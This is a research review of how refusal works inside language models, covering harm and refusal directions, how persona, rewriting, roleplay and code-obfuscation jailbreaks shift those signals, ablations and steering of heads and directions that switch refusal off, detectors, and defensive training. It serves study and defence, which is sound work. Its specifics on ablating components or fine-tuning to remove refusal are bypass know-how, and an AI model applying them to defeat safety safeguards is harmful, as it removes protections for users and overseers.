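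Before averaging individual displacements, it therefore helps to check whether they agree. Braun (2026) did this in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* for 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality, using a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. Steering with the average displacement was more reliable when the individual displacements pointed in similar directions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports related experiments in which steering shifted 29% to 43% of samples the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt used to find the direction. These results are about controlling behaviour, not detecting it, and displacements can disagree for reasons other than separate routes.

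A direction that can't separate all the outcomes may still be useful. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts how many members of one group a detector must include if it has to include every member of the other. In the opposite arrangement, a linear detector that catches all compliance must also flag at least half of the refusals, but one that never flags a refusal can still catch all the compliance on one of the two routes.

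Real jailbreaks may not fit any of these arrangements neatly. *HARC* (2026) describes three attacks, each of which shifts a model's harmfulness and refusal readings differently.

### When one nonlinear number is enough

In the opposite arrangement, no single direction separates refusals from compliance, but one coordinate, distance from the origin, does. This distance is at most 1 for refusals and exactly 4 for compliance on either route, so a threshold of 2 separates them perfectly.

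A neural network can easily compute something similar. Let x be the horizontal position. If the network applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, to both x and −x and adds the results, it gets the size of x without its sign. This is 4 on both routes and at most 1 for refusals. Without ReLU, the sum would always be 0. Wei and colleagues use pairs of this kind in a general construction. They also prove that linear maps which lose no information, such as rotating or stretching the activations, never change how separable two groups are. Since a model's layers include nonlinear steps, a direction can be missing at one layer and exist at the next, so a test at one layer doesn't show whether a direction exists at others.

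Distance from the centre is harder to use in a real model than in a drawing. Suppose an activation has 2,304 entries, as in Gemma 2-2B, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance from the centre then averages 2,304, with a standard deviation of about 68. A displacement of 4 units adds only 16 on average, which is too little to notice against that variation. Distance helps only when it is measured within the few dimensions that matter, and researchers have to find those first.

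A curved path gives another example of a useful nonlinear coordinate. Wu and Maggioni (2024), in *Conditional Regression for the Nonlinear Single-Variable Model*, study quantities that depend only on position along an unknown curve:

F(x) = f(Π(x)).

Here Π(x) is the position along the curve of the point closest to x, and f maps that position to a prediction. If the curve is a straight line, Π is an ordinary linear coordinate.

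One of their tests simulates a process in 40 dimensions that moves at random along a circular arc, with F as the committor. The arc covers 344°, and the two stable regions lie about 253° apart along it. No projection onto a straight line keeps the states in order, because an arc longer than a half circle always doubles back when projected. For instance, projecting onto the line that joins the two stable regions gives the starting region the same score as states 73° further along the arc, more than a quarter of the way to the other region.

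Wu and Maggioni estimated the committor at 40,000 states by running 40,000 simulations from each. Their method sorts the states by estimated committor, cuts them into slices, estimates the curve's direction in each slice and then fits the committor along the curve. The mean squared error was 0.0017, so a typical prediction was off by about 0.04. The circle was not visible in a random three-dimensional view of the data or in the three directions of greatest variance, so researchers relying on such plots could miss a path like this.

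This example shows less than the opposite routes do, because a single straight cut can still separate the two stable regions. Projection loses the order of the states between them. Wu and Maggioni also designed the forces so that the committor would depend almost entirely on position along the arc. Their method needs each slice to be a single piece of the curve. With two routes, states with the same committor could lie on separate curves, so the method would need an extra step to sort them.

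### Three failures that are easy to confuse

A single coordinate can be insufficient for three reasons, which need different remedies. Researchers may have learned the direction from only one route, no adequate direction may exist, or the coordinate may predict the outcome well without showing which route produced it.

One example of learning from a single route involves truth rather than refusal, and the routes are plain and negated sentences. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement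 above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain statements worked well on both kinds.

A single direction may still work when an AUROC is near 0, although a value that low suggests opposite routes. With the same disc of radius 1 and routes 120° apart, the direction learned from one route gives the other a score of −2, below every refusal, so its AUROC on that route is 0. But the direction midway between the routes gives both a score of 2, above every refusal. Researchers can check whether a single direction works by training a new one on both routes and testing it on fresh examples of both. If it works, the old direction failed only because of its training data.

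For truth, such a shared direction exists in many layers. *Truth is Universal* (2024) found one direction that separates true from false in plain statements and another that does so in negated statements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) adds two such directions to get a general truth direction and subtracts one from the other to get a "polarity" direction, which reverses under negation. If the two original directions were equally long and exactly opposite, their sum would be zero, like the average displacement of opposite routes.

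Poulis and colleagues measured both directions across the model's layers. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. By layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. Two directions may therefore be needed only for part of the model's computation.

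If no adequate direction exists, a linear probe trained on both routes will keep failing on new examples of those routes, however much training data it gets. Probes trained on each route separately will still work on their own route, and a suitable nonlinear probe will work on both. If these also fail, the layer being probed may not contain the information.

*On the combinatorics of the 2-class classification problem* (2017) reduces the question of whether the hulls of a given sample meet to a set of linear inequalities, which software can check exactly. But one mislabelled refusal among the compliant activations can make the hulls meet even when a direction separates all the other activations. *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers* deals with such outliers by shrinking the hulls away from them.

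The opposite error is more likely with few examples, because a probe can then fit even meaningless labels. Cover's theorem, described in the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), gives the probability that a plane through the origin can separate randomly labelled points. Unless the points are specially aligned, the probability is 100% when there are no more points than dimensions, and 50% when there are twice as many points as dimensions.

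Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *RAPTOR* that labelled activations are often nearly separable when there are few examples relative to dimensions. Accuracy on unseen examples varied much more across datasets. At the best layer of each of six models, their probe had an accuracy of about 99% on statements about cities but only 74% to 79% on a hate-speech dataset.

Hiding the route causes no forecasting errors, so a coordinate's accuracy doesn't show whether it combines several routes. For example, distance from the origin equals 4 on both of the opposite routes. To check for this, researchers can repeat the chemists' test on states with the same coordinate value, but compare their activations as well as their committors. If the committors agree but the activations form separate clusters, the coordinate may be combining several routes.

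In *Committor functions via tensor networks* (2021), states with the same committor value fell into two clusters in a simulated system with two stable states. The clusters matched the two narrow channels that transitions were expected to follow at low temperature. Researchers could look for such clusters near a committor of 0.5, where, according to *Following the Committor Flow*, the different mechanisms can be found. In a language model, though, clusters could also come from the topic or language of the prompts, so researchers would need to check that the clusters reflect different ways of reaching the outcome.

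## Do language models reach harmful compliance by several internal routes?

Language models, or at least small open ones, probably do reach harmful compliance by several internal routes. Some attacks get a model to comply while its activations still represent the request as harmful. Others make the activations resemble those for a harmless request. But researchers have mostly observed these differences without testing whether they cause compliance. Their interventions show that certain directions and components can switch refusal on or off, which is weaker than showing that different attacks work through different directions or components.

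### Separating harm from refusal

The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues could represent harm, refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by comparing activations at two tokens in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first was the last token of the user's request. The second was the last of the few formatting tokens that chat software adds after the request to mark where the model's reply should begin.

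Without the formatting tokens, the share of harmful requests that the models refused fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2.

Harm and refusal usually go together, so Zhao and colleagues needed exceptions to tell them apart: harmful requests that a model accepts, and harmless ones that it refuses, such as a finance question about how to "strangle" options. For each exception with activation h, they calculated

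s = cos(h, mean of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, mean of accepted harmless requests).

A positive s means the activation is more like those of refused harmful requests. At the last token of the request, s was mostly positive for harmful requests that the model accepted and negative for harmless requests that it refused. At the last formatting token, just before the reply, the signs were reversed. The activation therefore mainly reflects harm at the first position and refusal at the second.

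The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, but adding either direction can still make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer produced refusals 94% of the time, and adding the refusal direction produced them 100% of the time.

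To show that the directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, and required it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

This is good causal evidence for two separate signals, although the comparison is not quite even. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect otherwise. The refusal direction may simply make the model more likely to begin its answer with "No", which would fit their view that it represents the act of refusing.

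Representing harmfulness may also take more than one direction. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm, while the corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89. Subtracting this harmfulness direction from harmful requests of the same kind made the model answer "No" up to 100% of the time. The rate was 32% for the political campaigning direction and averaged 52% across all categories.

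### How attacks change the two signals

Zhao and colleagues measured both signals under three kinds of jailbreak. Gibberish suffixes and ready-made prompt templates generally lowered the refusal signal, but in some cases the harm signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes turned the harm signal negative, so the request looked harmless by this measure.

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) compares this result with an apparently conflicting one from 2024, in which Ball and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks weaken a harmfulness signal. Ball and colleagues measured the signal at the last token of the whole prompt, where Zhao and colleagues say activations mainly reflect refusal. This may explain part of the disagreement.

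*HARC*, a July 2026 study from researchers at Microsoft and two Chinese universities, plots attacks on a plane with harm on one axis and refusal on the other. The researchers computed both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then measured successful attacks of three kinds. In a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, each kind had its own pattern at layer 27:

| Kind of attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
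|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | High | Suppressed | High |
| Automated rewriting | Negative | Active | High |
| Code obfuscation | Low | Low | Moderate |

The rewriting result is odd because the model complies even though the refusal signal is active. If the measurement is right, a monitor that reads only the refusal direction would wrongly predict refusal for this route. The negative harm signal appears at nearly every layer of the Llama model, so it doesn't seem to result from the choice of layer.

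The three patterns are less distinct in Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Code obfuscation again overlaps with harmless prompts, but persona framing and rewriting both have moderate to high values on both axes. The evidence for three separate patterns therefore comes mainly from one model, although two models provide evidence that obfuscation differs from the other two attacks.

### Routes can merge during the reply and at some layers

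*HARC* also built a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from the first 32 tokens of replies. It ablated the original refusal direction to get harmful replies from models that would normally refuse. As the table shows, both signals were high during replies to persona framing and rewriting, even if one had been low in the prompt. These activations clustered with those for plain harmful requests. Under code obfuscation, the signals were weaker but still distinguishable from those for harmless text.

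The researchers conclude that the model registers the harm while writing it, but too late to stop. The recovery may look stronger than it usually is, because they plotted each kind of attack at the token where its signals peaked. Persona framing and rewriting could still count as two routes at the end of the prompt but one during the reply. A monitor that reads only the reply might detect the harm but not how the attack got past refusal.

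The number of distinguishable routes also depends on the layer. In the Llama model, the prompt's harm and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and separated in the last third of the network. According to the paper, all four directions, two from the prompt and two from the reply, collapse onto one shared axis at layer 12. This slightly overstates the similarity, because the two reply directions had a cosine of 0.45 there, an angle of about 63 degrees. Their cosine fell to 0.27 at layer 27, where the two harm directions were still aligned with each other, as were the two refusal directions.

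Qwen shows a different pattern across layers. The cosine similarity between its two prompt directions was only 0.05 to 0.17 across most layers, while the similarity between its reply directions rose from 0.42 at layer 12 to 0.69 at layer 27. A layer that separates the routes well in one model can therefore be a poor choice in another.

### Where the harm signal stops leading to refusal

If a model complies with a roleplay request that it still represents as harmful, something must keep that information from producing a refusal. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (August 2026) looked for where this happens. They used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 920 harmful requests from two benchmarks and four roleplay prompts. For every harmful request, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic and form. The roleplay prompts reduced refusal rates from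 41.0–99.4%, depending on the model and benchmark, to an average over the four prompts of 0–10.4%.

At each position, they subtracted the mean activation for the harmless requests from the mean for the harmful ones. If **r** is this difference without roleplay and **d** is the difference with it, their score is

(**d** · **r**) / (**r** · **r**).

A score of 1 means that the difference along **r** is as strong as before, and 0 means that none of it is left. For requests that the model stopped refusing under roleplay, the score in late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the reply. These figures come from one benchmark and the three models that still refused some requests under roleplay. When the models refused, the score just before the reply was 0.26 to 0.30. That is also a large drop, so weakening alone doesn't determine whether a model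 refuses, but the difference was weaker when the refusal disappeared.

The roleplay prompts for the Llama and Qwen models also left out a standard opening message that tells the model to be helpful, so the change in refusal might not come from roleplay alone. But Gemma's prompts had no such message in either condition, and Gemma showed a similar pattern, with scores of 0.80 and 0.11.

Chowdhury and colleagues then intervened on the tokens just before the reply. Adding back the missing difference restored refusal in up to 100% of cases. Removing the direction of **r** from plain harmful prompts stopped refusal in up to 96.8%. These are best-case figures, because they found and tested the directions on the same requests.

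In a later set of edits, evaluated on separate test requests, undoing the average effect of the fictional scenario reduced harmful compliance but also raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The edits may therefore make the model more likely to refuse requests in general, instead of repairing a link between harm and refusal.

More precise edits in the Llama model replaced the outputs of individual components with those from a prompt that lacked either the scenario or the closing instructions. For the scenario, replacing the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6) on 258 test pairs. For the closing instructions, the small feed-forward network in layer 10 had the largest effect, at 33.3 points. Different parts of one prompt can therefore affect refusal most strongly through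 different components. Further tests didn't establish how these components connect, and Chowdhury and colleagues don't claim to have found a complete pathway.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found another place where refusal can fail. They tried about 10,000 attacks and kept those that succeeded on requests the model otherwise refused, which left 176 for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 378 for Llama 2 with 7 billion. In each model, about 20 attention heads that normally contributed to refusal, most of them in the first four layers, became much less active under attack. Other heads, mainly in the middle layers, became more active.

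Yin and colleagues tested the suppressed heads by pushing the heads' outputs away from refusal on plain harmful requests. Changing eight heads raised harmful compliance from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2, while changing about 20 random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%. Changing these eight heads is therefore enough to switch refusal off, but Yin and colleagues note that real attacks may also work in other ways.

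The results pool several kinds of attack, so they can't show whether each kind suppresses the same heads. The signal also weakened under attack, though it didn't disappear. In the middle layers of Llama 2, average activation fell from 0.397 on plain harmful requests to 0.222 under attack, and in Llama 3 it fell from 0.0086 to 0.0062.

### Putting the harm signal to use

If some attacks leave the harm signal intact, a detector that reads it should catch requests that the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built one, called Latent Guard, from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It averages s over all layers at the last token of the request and flags the request if the average is above zero.

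Latent Guard caught 91% to 100% of successful suffix attacks across the three models. In the two Llama models, it caught 100% of template attacks but only 42% and 65% of persuasion attacks, as one would expect if persuasion weakens the signal that the detector uses. In Qwen2, however, it caught 75% of persuasion attacks and only 53.5% of template attacks, so the same kind of attack may take different routes in different models. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, caught at most 18% of the persuasion attacks.

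The detector did worse on other data. On a collection of real user conversations, it caught 34% of unsafe messages with Qwen2 and 32% with Llama 3, compared with 47% for Llama Guard 3. On another dataset, the Qwen2 version caught 20% to 51% of unsafe texts, depending on the category. Adding a few examples from the relevant category, 50 in one case, raised this to between 83% and 95%. This fits the finding that harmfulness directions differ between categories. The section after next covers the separate question of whether detectors transfer between kinds of attack.

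A further experiment shows that compliance doesn't require a weak harm signal. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm signal hardly changed.

*HARC* describes a training method that tries to make the two signals rise together. If p_harm and p_ref are the cosines of an activation with the two prompt directions, the penalty on a harmful request is

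max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref).

An activation with a harm cosine of 0.6 and a refusal cosine of 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.4, all of it because the refusal cosine is too low. On harmless requests, the method penalises positive values of either cosine. It applies the same rule during the reply. It also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and discourages changes to the model's answers to harmless ones.

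A judge model graded the replies to 100 harmful requests for each attack. On a scale where 0 means refusal and 1 means full compliance, the average scores before and after training were:

| Kind of attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated rewriting | 0.470 → 0.060 | 0.748 → 0.140 | 0.785 → 0.008 | 0.605 → 0.047 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 → 0.010 | 0.728 → 0.040 | 0.788 → 0.005 | 0.647 → 0.095 |
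| Nested fiction | 0.245 → 0.010 | 0.637 → 0.010 | 0.213 → 0.000 | 0.208 → 0.013 |
| Code obfuscation | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.417 → 0.340 | 0.688 → 0.242 | 0.632 → 0.438 |

Code obfuscation remained the hardest attack in every model. The researchers attribute this to both signals being weak in these prompts, which leaves the training little to amplify. That fits a separate route, though obfuscated requests could also be harder for other reasons.

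The large improvements on the other attacks are weaker evidence for the theory than they look, because ordinary training on the same examples also reduced the smaller Llama model's scores for the rewriting and persuasion attacks, to 0.047 and 0.037. But after ordinary training the model refused 24% of harmless prompts on one test, compared with 11% before training and 3.5% with the new method.

A fairer comparison removes only the penalties on the two signals. Without them, the score averaged over rewriting, persuasion and obfuscation was 0.233 in the smaller Llama model and 0.400 in the smaller Qwen model. With the full method, it was 0.120 and 0.173, so linking the signals seems to help. Linking them only in the prompt, and not during the reply, gave similar averages, though it did slightly better in Qwen, at 0.147. Someone with access to the model's weights can undo the protection by fine-tuning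 on about 160 harmful examples.

### Different routes or different wording?

Attacks that use persona prompts, persuasive essays or computer code could form separate clusters simply because their wording differs. *HARC* reduces this problem by measuring only harm and refusal, but wording could affect those measurements too. The plots also include only successful attacks. If failed attacks of the same kind fall in the same cluster, the cluster reflects the attack's style and doesn't explain its success.

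Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, show how wording can become part of the safety mechanism. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse several kinds of jailbreak, which reduced the average harmfulness score of its replies from 0.65 to 0.05. They fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it, and split the change into perpendicular directions, ordered by size. With ordinary refusal training, one direction was enough to describe the change in each of the first ten layers, and the number needed peaked around layer 20.

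The largest direction responded mainly to harmful subjects and predicted refusal well in later layers. Smaller ones responded to features of particular attacks, such as words that set up a fictional scene or assign the model a role. Removing one of these smaller directions at layer 14 stopped the model refusing one family of attacks but did not affect its refusal of others. Removing the largest direction at layer 25 eliminated the model's ability to refuse.

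This is the clearest causal separation between attack families in these studies, but it concerns routes to refusal rather than harmful compliance. The model had learned to recognise one family partly through a direction specific to that family, which fed into a more general refusal signal. Pan and colleagues had trained the model on these families, so a model with different safety training might not have the same directions.

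Pan and colleagues also found that the model had partly learned to recognise wording instead of harm. When they had another model rephrase attacks to avoid the words that most influenced refusal, 42% still succeeded after training with 80 examples of each attack, compared with 12% or less for the other attacks. They warn that models may learn such "spurious correlations" from safety training.

Yin and colleagues provide more evidence that wording matters. They traced the suppression of the early heads to the text the attack adds around the request. The words of the request affected the suppressed heads and the more active ones about equally. The added text may be what turns the heads off, in which case wording is how this route works, but this part of the study only observed activations.

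Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the three heads in layer 15 distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it. Transferring the heads' outputs between two such prompts reduced harmful compliance by 44 to 59 points, but transfers between different wordings of the "analyse" instruction also changed compliance. The heads clearly influence compliance, but this test doesn't show that they represent the difference between acting out and analysing.

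A crossover experiment would help to show whether attacks take different internal routes or differ only in wording. Researchers could add the harmfulness direction to successful rewriting attacks, where the harm signal is low, and to successful persona attacks, where it is already high. If the two kinds of attack use different routes, this should restore refusal much more often for rewriting attacks. Adding the refusal direction would be less informative, since it could restore refusal on either route. None of these studies reports this comparison.

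Nearly all the detailed evidence also comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The training results in *HARC* extend to 70 and 72 billion, but they cover only behaviour and don't show that the larger models have the same three patterns. Yin and colleagues obtained too few successful attacks on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for more than a preliminary analysis. In their main experiments, Chowdhury and colleagues turned off the reasoning mode of the one model that had it. Measurements at the end of the prompt would miss any further routes that arise while a model reasons.

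## If there are many refusal directions, why does steering act like one control?

Steering can act like one control because several causes of refusal seem to feed into a shared later step, and steering that step has much the same effect whatever the cause. The evidence is incomplete, because much of it comes from steering models so strongly that they refuse almost everything, and removing refusal is less uniform than adding it.

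### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of prompts that a model should not simply answer. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. Four cover requests that need abilities the model lacks, treat it as a person, leave out necessary information or are too ambiguous to answer. The last category comes from a test of over-refusal, which is when models refuse harmless prompts that sound harmful.

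Each category's direction is the difference in mean activations, just before the reply, between 32 prompts from that category and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees. The directions for hate speech and crime were nearly the same (0.92), while those for incomplete requests and over-refusal were almost perpendicular (−0.06). Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences, because redrawing the prompts within a category gave cosines of 0.97 to 0.99.

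They then steered three models along each direction, using 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. Strong steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B mostly behaved the same way. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had a weaker effect in Llama and left Qwen's refusal rates for the two groups at 50% and 47%.

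At a strength of 100, the test can hardly detect differences between directions, since a model that refuses everything looks the same whichever direction caused it. Lower strengths are more informative. At 30, the direction for professional advice made Gemma refuse 98% of the prompts it should refuse and 82% of those it should answer. For the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, the figures were 95% and 38%.

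Differences in scale explain part of this gap. Doubling the strength of the second direction gave 100% and 66%, close to the crime direction's 98% and 66% at a strength of 30. So the directions make similar trade-offs at different strengths, but the advice direction caused more needless refusals than the crime direction at the same rate of correct refusals. The baseline is also uncertain, because in the full Llama results the unsteered model refused 44% of the first group and 26% of the second, not half of each.

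The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, all its refusals cited its own nature or limits. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of refusals were on the grounds that the request was unclear, even though the prompts were harmful. The pattern was weaker in the other two models, where the first direction mostly produced refusals on safety grounds.

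The topic of the prompts explains only part of this. Joad and colleagues rewrote 32 safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, keeping the subject matter, and built a new direction from the rewritten prompts. Steering with it raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. But rewriting safety prompts as unclear requests had no such effect, perhaps because the harm was still obvious.

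### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out why different directions have similar effects. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary for Gemma has 16,384 entries, called latents. Ideally, each latent has one recognisable meaning, such as a request for illegal goods, and is inactive on most inputs.

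For each category, Joad and colleagues ranked the latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At layer 20, 893 latents were in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. They describe these as a reusable core of refusal features. Other latents appear for only a few categories and match particular subjects or styles, such as threats or requests to transcribe audio. Steering with the average direction of only ten top latents again raised both correct and needless refusals, while random latents had much weaker effects.

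The size of the core may be exaggerated. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports that only about 91 latents are active at a time in an autoencoder of this kind. A list of 1,000 could therefore include many latents that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, and latents that are almost never active could fill the same places in every list. A shared latent may also not have the same meaning across datasets. A language model labelled one of them as requests for harmful public messages when given all the data, but as requests for unsupported formats when given one dataset.

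### Removing refusal is less uniform than adding it

When Joad and colleagues ablated a safety direction in Gemma, the model no longer refused any of their test requests about crime, hate speech or inappropriate topics. But it still refused 34% to 45% of requests in the four categories about ability and clarity. After ablation, Llama and Qwen refused 11% to 49% of requests in those categories. The test used prompts that Gemma normally refuses, so the figures for Llama and Qwen don't show how far their refusal rates fell.

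One shared decision could produce this pattern. Suppose the first entry of an activation is a refusal signal, the second marks harm and the third marks an unclear request. The direction for harmful requests is (1, 1, 0) and the direction for unclear ones is (1, 0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.5. If the decision to refuse depends only on the first entry, adding either direction has the same effect on the chance of refusal. The other two entries can affect only the wording.

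An unclear request has the activation (1, 0, 1). Ablating the harm direction leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), so half of the refusal signal remains. Ablating the average of the two directions, (1, 0.5, 0.5), leaves (0, −0.5, 0.5) and removes the signal completely.

On this account, a direction built from all the categories should remove refusal broadly. Joad and colleagues found that directions built by simply taking three prompts from each category stopped an average of 46% of refusals in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen. They report higher figures for their all-category direction (81%, 70% and 87%), but in their detailed results these figures are for other directions. The Gemma and Llama figures are the best of five runs with a direction built from short questions that the model had refused curtly, and the Qwen figure is for a direction built from a single safety dataset.

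A fairly broad refusal direction seems to exist, since the version with short questions still averaged 79%, 66% and 51%. But its breadth may not come from mixing categories. In Gemma, the direction from the single safety dataset stopped 76% of refusals, while one built from a different selection of prompts in the same dataset stopped only 2%.

The example also doesn't explain why removing a single direction has so little effect in Gemma. Removing any one of the 11 category directions stopped at most about 14% of refusals. Removing the direction for requests that treat the model as a person stopped under 2%, even in a group that included such requests. Adding that direction is enough to make Gemma refuse, but Gemma seems able to refuse without it.

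### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by adjusting a random vector step by step instead of averaging activations. They continued until adding the vector caused refusal and ablating it removed refusal, while changing answers to harmless requests as little as possible.

They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A concept cone contains every combination

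λ₁**b**₁ + λ₂**b**₂ + … + λ_N**b**_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. The vectors **b** are perpendicular to each other, and every direction in the cone should control refusal. With two vectors the cone is a quarter of a plane. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, however, more of the directions they sampled from a cone worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

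Perpendicular directions can act on the same decision, so they need not be separate mechanisms. In the example above, (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) are perpendicular, yet adding either one raises the refusal signal by the same amount. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, for five traits in two models, many different vectors changed behaviour in the same way, so the effect of steering could not show what any of them represented.

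Perpendicular directions can also affect each other. If **r** and **v** are perpendicular, ablating **v** leaves the component along **r** unchanged at that point in the network. But later layers combine the whole activation nonlinearly, so what they add along **r** may depend on **v**. Wollschläger and colleagues built a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual difference in means and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

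They therefore proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that roughly pass this test and still affect refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together made more jailbreaks succeed, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

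Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Their results are some of the best evidence against a purely one-dimensional account, but a shared decision could produce part of them. In the example, ablating (1, 1, 0) doesn't change the component along (1, −1, 0), yet ablating both removes a refusal signal that neither ablation removes alone. They also trained all their directions on the same target replies, which they had produced by intervening on the difference in means. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully separate mechanisms.

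### Where the causes might meet

Khindkar and Povarova tested whether separate mechanisms or a shared one made a model refuse harmful requests and questions about its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. In Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, ablating 250 latents linked to harm reduced refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 55% but left refusal of system-prompt questions at 100%. Ablating latents linked to system-prompt questions reduced refusal of those questions to 35%, while refusal of harmful requests was still 95%. Much of the drop to 35% was a change from outright refusal to evasion, since the model revealed little more than before.

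At layer 31 of 42, ablating the harm latents weakened both kinds of refusal. Khindkar and Povarova favour separate circuits, because the two sets of latents matter at different depths. But two causes feeding one decision would also produce separate effects in the middle layers and overlapping effects later. Neither reading is secure with about 20 prompts of each kind and three layers.

Adding the harm direction to activations for system-prompt questions raised the model's use of words and phrases typical of safety refusals from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, but the model still refused most of the questions. Adding random directions of the same size gave at most 2.2. This supports the finding that a direction can change the stated reason for refusing without changing the decision.

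The causes could combine at the token just before the reply. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that activations there vary along about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four open models, compared with more than 33 at tokens within the text in three of them. This is a bottleneck, but a low number is unsurprising because the token belongs to the fixed chat format. Even eight dimensions could carry several refusal signals.

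The shared step need not happen all at once. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual model in which adding a harm direction at layer 10 made refusal more likely for about two layers before the effect disappeared. Adding it again at every generated token restored refusal, with a recovery score of 0.65. The decision in that model seems to form as the reply is generated.

Some refusals may bypass the shared step. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that one direction was enough to add or remove safety refusals in Qwen (3 billion parameters) and Llama (8 billion). When an instruction told the models to refuse every request, ablating the safety direction had little effect. Even ablating five directions built for this kind of refusal failed to remove it in Llama, and in Qwen it made the text less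 coherent. But Wang and colleagues built those directions from activations at the end of finished replies, which may be the wrong place to look for a decision made earlier.

### Written reasoning as a second input

A reasoning model can also read its own chain of thought when it decides whether to refuse. Yang and colleagues separated the effect of this text from the effect of steering in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They used 100 harmful requests, all of which the model normally refused, and steered it away from refusal:

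| Steering | Chain of thought | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Direction from the end of the request | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Direction from the end of the reasoning | Original, kept fixed | 43% |
| Direction from the end of the request | Removed | 70% |
| Direction from the end of the request | Written again under steering | 94% |
| None | Copied from a steered run | 48% |

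With the original reasoning in place, steering often failed, even though it changed the activations directly. Removing the reasoning made steering more effective, which suggests that the reasoning had been restoring the refusal signal. Reasoning copied from a steered run also led the model to comply in almost half the cases without steering (last row).

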